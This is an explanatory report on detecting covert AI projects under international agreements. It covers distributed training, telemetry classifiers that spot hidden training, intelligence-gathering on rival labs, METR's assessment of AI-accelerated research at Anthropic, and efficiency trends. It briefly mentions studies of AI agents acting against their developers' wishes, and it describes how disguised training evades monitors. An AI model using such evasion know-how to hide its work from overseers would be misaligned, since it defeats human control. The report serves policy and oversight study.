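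Scher cites an analysis of the new methods in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100s. That suggests a hidden project could do a lot of useful research with very little hardware. But engineers at leading companies report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances bring their full benefit only at large scale. A project that can't run large experiments would waste time on ideas that fail at scale.

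The covert project could also learn from everyone else's research, which Plan A requires companies to publish so that no company or government can secretly get ahead. *AI 2040* describes a company reporting early progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it, and calls this "a huge gift" to any covert projects. A covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a data center, so the plan restricts research on better algorithms and lets the open projects grow mainly by adding chips. It also calls for regulators to favour advances that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware.

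One of the plan's authors considers covert projects much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI systems have started to automate AI research. A covert project could then take those systems with it and continue the research with few people. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that the group remains substantially uncertain. It has asked other researchers to improve the analysis.

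### Falling behind and becoming dangerous

In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This would reassure a government that fears military defeat, because a secret project gives its owner little advantage if the open projects have much better AI.

It is less reassuring if the main worry is that developers lose control of their AI. The hidden project would then be dangerous once it reached a certain level of ability, even if other projects had reached that level years earlier. Better AI elsewhere might help to contain the damage, but Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act does not treat a project as safer because it is behind. Plan A also has the open projects pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. A slower project that ignored the pause could use that time to catch up and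 then overtake them.

In the discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project says that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would give its owner little advantage under Plan A, but might give a larger one under a plan that stopped everyone else. By 2040, the covert project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research, while the rest of the world had made no progress. A stricter agreement may therefore need a more thorough search. The member doesn't think the comparison clearly favours either plan.

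### Objections to the forecast

One critic compares the hidden hardware with the human brain, which by a common but very uncertain estimate performs about 10^15 operations per second. An H100 performs about as many, so 1.5 million of them would match 1.5 million brains. On this view, the covert project already has enough hardware for superintelligence and lacks only the right algorithm. One author replies that this is a reason to hold back algorithms and let computing grow, as Plan A does, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. That answer works only if the restrictions on research hold, and it doesn't stop the covert project from finding the algorithm itself.

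Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge. Someone else asks what happens if the restrictions succeed and only the American and Chinese governments have the algorithm. Each could then secretly run a superintelligence, and those two governments are best able to hide a large project. The commenter who wants the restrictions accepts that this outcome would still be very bad and hopes mainly for delay.

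A third critic thinks the worry about secret projects is excessive, because governments that fear AI enough to sign such a strict agreement would not want to build it secretly, and few others could hide 100,000 GPUs. This critic would dismantle the factories that make the chips, and estimates that espionage would then have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project. For a ten-year project, 70% corresponds to a yearly chance of about 11%. Others reply that governments that fear AI would still be tempted to cheat, because however low the two governments set the limit on AI, each would gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it.

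The same critic points out that chips wear out, perhaps after about five years. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and the project couldn't replace them, only about a tenth would still work after ten years. Over the decade, the project would get less than half the computing it would have had if no chips had failed. This supports the paper's forecast of slow progress. Chip failures also give the searcher another chance to find the project, because an operator who wants to keep going has to buy more chips when the agreement already has chip sales under close watch.

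Plan A may be more vulnerable in another way, because it fills the world with data centers and robots. A covert project that developed a more capable AI might try to seize some of them. Without them, it would have to build its own, and others would probably notice.

Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, raises a similar worry about governments that break the agreement openly. The "dry tinder" is all the computing that Plan A allows but keeps away from the most dangerous research. A government that broke the agreement could quickly redirect it to that research. The plan would therefore put American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's if it detected a violation. Davidson first questions whether either side would detect one quickly and reliably enough. With millions of chips already installed, the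 violator might need only a short time, so even a high yearly chance of discovery might not be enough.

The authors expect searchers to improve over time. In their scenario, lie detectors and better methods of checking AI systems have made governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without such technology, they still think someone would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e, though with less confidence. Today's lie detectors are much weaker. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even an unreliable test could help by giving investigators a reason to look further.

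## Training spread over many sites

Satellite images and electricity records work best for finding large sites, and for years training a strong AI model required one. Distributed training, in which computers at several sites train one model and exchange updates over a network, makes a large site less necessary. In March 2026 a company called Covenant AI described a model that at least 70 separate participants had trained over the ordinary internet. The next month Google reported training a model across four regions of the United States. Both models were far smaller than the strongest of their time. A covert project could use the same methods to do without a large site, but it would need more chips and people.

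### Why the chips usually sit together

A model learns in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of examples and calculate how to change every weight so that the model predicts those examples slightly better. To go faster, developers put copies of the model on many groups of chips, give each group different examples, and average the resulting changes before the next step, so the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips update each other several times a second. Developers therefore usually put them in one building and connect them with very fast cables.

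Over a slow network this is hopeless. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and took about 235,000 steps to train. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, exchanging the changes for a single step would take

2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

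and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

### Averaging less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets the copies drift apart for a while. Each site starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps. It then works out how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these changes:

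new shared weights = old shared weights + step size × average change

Every site then continues training from the combined result. Each update also carries over part of the previous one, which works better than just averaging the weights. If the sites exchange changes once every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data as in ordinary training. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) used eight copies of the model and matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

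Their models were small, so it was unclear whether the method would work for larger ones. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes with both methods and compared how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
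| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The percentages show how much larger the prediction error was than with ordinary training. More copies increase the error, but the gap with ordinary training shrinks as models grow, and with two copies the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training. But with four copies, the gap was no smaller at 10 billion weights than at 2.4 billion. The experiments used at most eight copies, far fewer than a project with hundreds of sites would need.

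The original method also makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this constraint. Each site trains at its own pace, while a central coordinator collects parts of the model from whichever sites have reported, gives more weight to those that have done more work, and sends back the update. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, while the new method did so 88% of the time with the chips split into eight groups. The two methods produced about equally good models at sizes of up to 9 billion weights.

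Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can supply. Google also combined two generations of its chips in one run without losing quality, so a searcher can't assume that older chips no longer matter. Differences in speed and data between sites can still reduce quality, though *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that recovers some of the loss.

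### Covenant-72B

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "decentralised" for runs in which many independent participants contribute computers and no central body coordinates them. Google's experiment doesn't meet this definition because Google owned all the chips. No project has fully met it, but Covenant-72B came fairly close. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training. A program called a validator checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain, a shared public ledger, recorded the participants.

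Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that the model has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total was

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

A single site with 1,000 H100s would take about two weeks to complete this run, by the formula used for other runs. On average, 17 participants contributed to each round.

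The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion weights that was also trained over the internet, was 82%. The improvement came mostly from compression. Participants sent only the largest changes, in rounded form, and saved the rest for later rounds, which cut the data sent more than 146-fold.

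Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained on almost twice as many tokens and on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. *ImportAI 449* (2026) argues that people would have been happy with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

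The run was also entirely public. It is good evidence that people can train a mid-sized model this way, but very little evidence about whether they could do so in secret.

### How far internet training could grow

When Epoch AI reviewed the field in December 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the strongest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

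Epoch AI doubts that training runs over the internet will catch up, mainly because it doesn't expect volunteers to contribute enough chips. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. The Bitcoin network runs on about $30 billion of equipment, which would buy an AI data center of roughly a gigawatt. From these two precedents, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow between 50- and 5,000-fold. It thinks the current growth of 20-fold a year could last another three to six years, but at that rate even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three. Growth would therefore have to slow down well before internet training caught up.

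| Training run | FLOP | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | one-eighth |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Marin's 535-billion-weight model | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| 100 days of Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10^25 | 40 times |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10^26 | up to 200 times |
| A data center worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^27 | 6,000 times |

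In September, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a training run by Marin, an open research project. Even with donated chips, Marin planned to use five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B's compute falls within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier internet runs, so it doesn't show that the 20-fold growth has continued.

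A searcher, however, needs to compare internet runs with the smallest run that could be dangerous, which may be well below the largest run of the day. An internet run 200 times the size of Covenant-72B would reach 10^26 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's doubts about recruiting volunteers also don't apply to a state that already owns the chips.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than some other stages of training, because much of the work consists of producing attempts at a task, and computers can do this separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2 used this approach on more than 800 machines to try to improve an existing open-weight model. Kryś and colleagues note that later tests found the resulting model no better than the original, and possibly worse, though the reason is unclear. As developers use more of their compute for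 later stages such as reinforcement learning, a larger share of a project could take place at scattered sites.

### What spreading a run costs

Low-communication methods reduce the data that sites exchange, but they usually increase the compute a model needs. Epoch AI calculates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one copy of the model to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a run in one place. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 copies, so this is only a rough guide.

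Each site also needs enough memory. With DiLoCo and the method behind Covenant-72B, every site must hold a complete copy of the model, plus several more numbers that training stores for each weight, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the cost of renting a machine that could take part in Covenant-72B at about $50 an hour, too much for most volunteers.

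Orion-100B tested a way around this limit by giving each participant only part of the model. The participants then had to pass intermediate results to one another during every step, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of a data center. The model had 100 billion weights, more than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B, so it shows that the system works but not that it can produce a good model.

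Distributed training also takes more engineering. The first public version of Orion's system broke down almost immediately. Its developers rewrote their software several times and ran about 750 experiments over a year before trying to train the large model. Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule because fewer participants joined than planned, and later adjust the settings when progress stalled. A covert project would need engineers who could solve such problems, and people to install and repair machines at many sites instead of one.

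Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that if rules register only large clusters, developers could use smaller ones to exceed the rules' limits, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The main uncertainty is whether much larger runs would work better or worse than estimated, because the estimated losses come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies.

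### What changes for the searcher

Spreading a training run over several sites does not necessarily make it hard to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Companies might divide a run this way because no single place could supply enough electricity, although Epoch AI expects them to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each site would draw about 800 megawatts, roughly as much as Stargate Abilene, and analysts could find it by the usual methods.

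With hundreds of small sites, satellites and electricity records would be much less useful, because each site could look like an ordinary office or workshop. Network traffic would also be weaker evidence. The participants in INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only about once every 38 minutes, whereas conventional training requires constant exchanges. If a project rents its chips, one cloud company's records may show only a small part of the run. Kryś and colleagues think the whole run would be difficult to recognise unless the companies shared information.

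A project with more sites gives the searcher more chances to find one of them. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding a single large site. If the project used 50 small sites instead, and the search had an independent 5% chance of finding each, it would find at least one 92% of the time. If the chance per site were only 1%, it would find at least one 39% of the time. The effect of spreading out therefore depends heavily on how quickly sites become harder to find as they get smaller, and nobody has measured this. Finding all 50 would be almost impossible without other leads, but the first site might provide some, such as the supplier who sold the chips or the company that paid the rent.

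Spreading training over more sites also increases the number of people who could report it. If each person who knew about the project had a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year, the yearly chance of exposure would be 22% with 50 people and 63% with 200. The real increase could be smaller, because many of the extra staff might not know what the machines were for. Whistleblower programmes would still have more potential informants, and a chip registry would have more purchases to compare.

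Spreading chips over many sites doesn't change how many are missing in chip accounting, and it can make a given shortfall less alarming because training takes longer. At one site, 100,000 missing H100e could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the same chips would need about six months to train an equally good model if they were spread over 10,000 sites, which would give the searcher about five more months. However, the searcher would also have to locate many more small clusters before it knew how many chips were missing.

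The project would also be harder to stop. Google's system kept training when the researchers simulated the loss of entire groups of chips, and Covenant-72B continued as participants came and went. A saboteur who disabled one site out of fifty would slow such a run by only about 2%. The coordinator is a better target, because the sites can't combine their work without it. But Google's coordinator runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so the project could probably replace it quickly, and a search for AI chips might never find it.

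## Telling a dangerous project from ordinary computing

A searcher who has located one large data center, or fifty small ones, still has to find out what the chips are doing. They might be recommending videos on a social network, answering customers' questions, training next year's commercial model, or training a model that would let its owner dominate everyone else. All four jobs can run on the same chips in the same building.

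### What an outsider can learn about a site

A searcher may know who owns a site, how much power it draws and roughly how many chips it holds. But the more important a question is about how those chips are used, the less evidence there is from outside the site to answer it.

| Question | Evidence from outside | Evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site running? | Heat, turning fans, electricity use | Not needed |
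| Is it training a model or running one? | Weak hints from power use and network traffic | Readings from the chips |
| What is the model for? | Products, research papers, job advertisements, informants | Code, training data, interviews with staff |
| How close is the project to a dangerous AI? | Models it has released, research it has published | Tests of unreleased models, internal forecasts |

Even the developer may not know whether a model will be dangerous. MIRI points out that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. They can also make a model considerably more capable after training it.

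An operator can also change a site's purpose without changing its hardware. A company that sells AI programs that write code could use the same programs to design their successors. The site would still mostly run finished models, as it does for customers, so even a searcher who could tell training from inference might miss the change.

### Arnold's case against observation

In August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well enough for MAIM, the standoff based on threats of sabotage, to work. Arnold gives four reasons:

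- Chips, data centers and computing power are a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much.
- A breakthrough could come faster than a rival can detect it and respond.
- Many laboratories are working on advanced AI, often at several sites each.
- Spying on AI projects could itself provoke a conflict.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-authored MAIM, and Adam Khoja replied the following month in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence instead of MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, and that MAIM at least gives them ways to communicate before they attack. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it doesn't make a rival's progress any easier to see.

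### DeepSeek R1

Arnold's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. It competed with the best American models and reportedly cost far less to train. A week later, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value, including $589 billion from Nvidia, according to R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 1*. Some market watchers attributed these losses to R1.

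The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had told senior American officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, so at least part of the government knew about the company. Outsiders can't tell how much the intelligence agencies knew, because most of their work is classified. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS paper on chip smuggling, told Congress that the first American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of what its model could do.

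DeepSeek's advances would not have been visible from outside its data centers. In CFR's *DeepSeek*, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum notes that the company's engineers programmed their chips at a low level to get around limited bandwidth and used reinforcement learning without human intervention to improve the model. Neither advance requires a larger building or more chips, so a searcher who estimated DeepSeek's progress from its hardware would have guessed too low.

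R1 is weaker evidence that a searcher would miss a dangerous project altogether. DeepSeek still depended on American-made hardware, as CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* notes, so chip accounting could have led to it. DeepSeek was also an "open secret" to many people in the industry, according to Institutional Investor, and AI companies closely follow their competitors' papers. One explanation in Institutional Investor is that Americans assumed their lead was insurmountable. If so, people misread the available evidence, and more satellites or spies would not have fixed that.

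DeepSeek also ended the surprise when it released the model, because anyone could then download and test it. A government that kept such a model secret might have left its rivals unaware of it for much longer.

This kind of mistake would matter little under an agreement that bans every large concentration of chips, but a state that relies on MAIM has to know when DeepSeek is getting close.

### Whether there would be time to react

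Arnold's second point depends on how fast AI could improve once it does its own research. Hendrycks and Khoja call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and propose it as a red line, a development that would provoke sabotage. Arnold worries about a breakthrough within minutes, hours or days, the fastest case Bostrom considered. Another critic, David Abecassis, suggests days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think gives rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

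Recent evidence makes a timeline of years look less likely. AI now does a large part of the research at some companies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that studied how much AI speeds up research at one of these companies, but took no part in the study. It lasted eleven weeks, with the company's cooperation. An investigation of that length would use up about a fifth of the year before any government had decided what to do.

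The searcher may also not know when a recursion has begun. MIRI expects AI's help to researchers to increase smoothly, so no particular day marks the start. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, where they call it "salami slicing": a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Months of warning therefore help only a state that is already watching closely and has decided beforehand how much automation it will tolerate.

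### Many laboratories and many spies

Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, and several more in Europe. A large intelligence agency could probably follow a few dozen known organisations, so tracking them seems a less serious problem than finding unknown ones. Arnold acknowledges that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which allows outsiders to test them.

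The two sides may not know equally much about each other, though. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax and expects Chinese ones to be much harder to infiltrate. China might then have a fairly good idea of American progress while the United States had to guess about China's. Even if China correctly saw no reason to attack, the United States might still do so.

The Cold War offers some reassurance about espionage, since the superpowers mostly tolerated each other's spying and later protected satellite observation by treaty. But an AI spy might be able to steal the model itself, whereas a spy assessing a Soviet missile could not bring it home. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter defending MAIM under their article considers such theft arguably a form of sabotage, because it reduces the thief's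 disadvantage. That may reassure a government that fears domination by its rival, but if the danger is that developers lose control of their AI, stealing a dangerous model creates a second dangerous project.

Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced and so avoid sabotage. A searcher would then have to doubt reports that a rival is behind as well as reports that it is ahead.

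### Demanding to see inside

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to supplement spying with inspections and other forms of verification, and think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI calls this circular. To threaten sabotage credibly, a state must be able to tell when its rival has crossed the red line, and for that it needs the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as the rival's other industries. MIRI considers this kind of blackmail unprecedented and expects states to resist it.

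Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison holds for the state being warned, which may stay well away from a vague limit, but it is less helpful for the state giving the warning, which has to detect a violation. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a foreign government could easily miss that a company's research had become fully automated.

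A state could also make its AI progress hard for rivals to assess. Wildeford and Delaney describe one strategy in which the United States would do this while protecting its data centers and threatening massive retaliation. They consider it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that strengthened its defenses and refused inspections would confirm its hostile intentions. But companies have good reasons to keep secrets from competitors, so secrecy alone is a weak sign of a dangerous project.

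### Recognising training from the chips

Anyone with access to a set of chips has a fairly good technical way to tell whether the chips are training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a method that doesn't require access to the model, data or code. It uses nine basic measurements that modern Nvidia chips report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Reading these once a second doesn't measurably slow the chips.

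The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of graphics processor, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Some runs trained models, some used finished models, and the rest did unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. The researchers then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to classify short stretches of these recordings as model training or something else.

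The method works partly because training a model uses more energy than running it. In both cases a chip calculates the model's output, but in training it must also work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computing as calculating the output. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it. An operator can spread this work out over time but can't avoid it.

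Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier. They disguised training in 20 general ways over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% correctly classified |
| Other work wrongly classified as training | 3.1% |
| Disguises the classifier had not seen before | 95.2% correctly classified on average |
| Unseen disguises for training on several chips | At least 99.6% detected |
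| Unseen disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier | 43–87% detected |

The high detection rate for several chips is encouraging, because any large project uses many. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and a large training run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of the training runs also doesn't list reinforcement learning, which may be harder to recognise because it involves so much inference.

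All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company can read them directly from machines it rents out, so it could check whether a customer was training a model without itself looking at the customer's data. This might have helped in a case like Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand, if the cloud company was honest. An operator who owns the chips could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that to prevent this, the chip must protect its measurements from tampering, sign them before sending them to the inspector, and verify that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

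An observer outside the site has none of the nine readings. The closest substitute is the whole building's electricity use. Inference used less power than training in measurements at Microsoft's data centers, but a building's total also depends on how many chips are busy, and one site can do both at once.

Even a perfect classifier would detect only training. It would flag a bank training a model to recognise fraud, but it might miss a thousand AI systems doing research on their own successors, at least until they started training one.

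### What METR found at Anthropic

To judge how close a project is to success, an investigator needs information that few outsiders see. For example, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

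METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

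METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. A searcher who knew the size of every Anthropic training run therefore could not have explained the speed-up from that information.

Watching Anthropic's products would not have been enough either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen one sudden improvement and otherwise no change in pace, but that the acceleration becomes clear when you include the unreleased models. Mowshowitz also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

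METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. A searcher would want this information to estimate how long a project has left.

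In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it called it plausible that the factor was above 2, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

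Companies don't always need to hide this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. It states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, with a few stated exceptions. Research speed is probably a more sensitive subject because a competitor could use the details.

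An intelligence agency with a source inside Anthropic would not have to respect the redactions, but it would probably get only a few documents at a time and be unable to question fifteen employees about them. Even full access would leave uncertainty. METR writes that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. If a project needed four more years at the old pace, METR's speedup range of 1.3 to 3 would put the time needed between sixteen months and about three years. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety research and making models more capable, so METR couldn't confirm that split even though the company was cooperating.

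### The cost of a mistake

Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was racing towards superintelligence, and sabotage what was actually a national cloud computing service. Or it might overlook a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first.

If the second mistake is much worse than the first, it can make sense to attack a site that is probably innocent. Suppose an attack does the same harm whether or not the site is dangerous. On average, attacking does more good than harm if

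chance the site is dangerous × chance the attack prevents the catastrophe × harm of the catastrophe > harm of the attack

The table shows how likely it must be that a site is dangerous before an attack is worthwhile. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Harm of the attack, as a share of the catastrophe | Attack works 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |
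| 20% | 22% | 40% | Never worthwhile |

To someone who expects human extinction, the damage to a data center is negligible, so counting that damage alone, the required probability that the site is dangerous is close to zero. The main harm an attack risks is war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If an attack has a 5% chance of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe, and a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe if the site is dangerous, the attacker should be at least 10% sure that it is.

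That rule still allows too many attacks. In the earlier example of a test that flagged 239 sites, each flagged site had about a 16% chance of holding a rival project, so the rule would recommend attacking all of them. But 239 attacks, each with an independent 5% chance of starting a war, would almost certainly start one. The rule wrongly treats each site separately, although the risks of the attacks add up and the catastrophe can happen only once. It also counts every successful attack as preventing the catastrophe, even if another dangerous project survives.

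Hendrycks and Khoja would start with small acts of sabotage and become more aggressive only if the rival continued. This would make a mistake less harmful, but smaller attacks are also less likely to work. If the harm from an attack fell from 5% to 1% of the harm from the catastrophe, and its chance of success fell from 50% to 10%, the attacker would still need to be 10% sure that the target was dangerous. The main advantage of starting small may be the information gained, because a government running a harmless cloud service could respond by opening it to inspectors.

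Waiting for better evidence is sensible if the project is years from success but reckless if it is weeks away. Arnold fears that two states unable to tell how close the other is would push each other to attack early. Each would want to strike first because it would expect the other to strike as soon as it suspected that superintelligence was close, even if both projects were far from it.

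## How falling compute requirements make the search harder

The amount of computing needed to build a dangerous AI is falling, which reduces the number of chips a searcher can safely miss. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, and each generation of chips performs more operations per watt. A training run that needs a 38-megawatt site today might in two years need only as much power as an office tower. A site that was too small to matter when the search began can become dangerous even if its operator adds no chips.

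### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields. To measure a gain, researchers choose a level of performance and compare the computing that an older and a newer training method need to reach it:

efficiency gain = FLOP needed with the old method ÷ FLOP needed with the new method

If the old method took 10^26 FLOP and the new one takes 2 × 10^25, the gain is fivefold. "Method" here covers everything except the hardware, including model design, training procedure and data selection.

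In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared hundreds of language models and estimated a gain of about threefold a year. The next year, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold by a different route. They first had to solve a problem with AI tests, which go out of date quickly: early models fail the new tests completely, and recent models get nearly everything right on the old ones. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

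capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *k* is how strongly capability responds to more computing and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms was therefore worth as much as multiplying the training compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

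The result is very uncertain because the value of *k* comes from only three families of four models each.

| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
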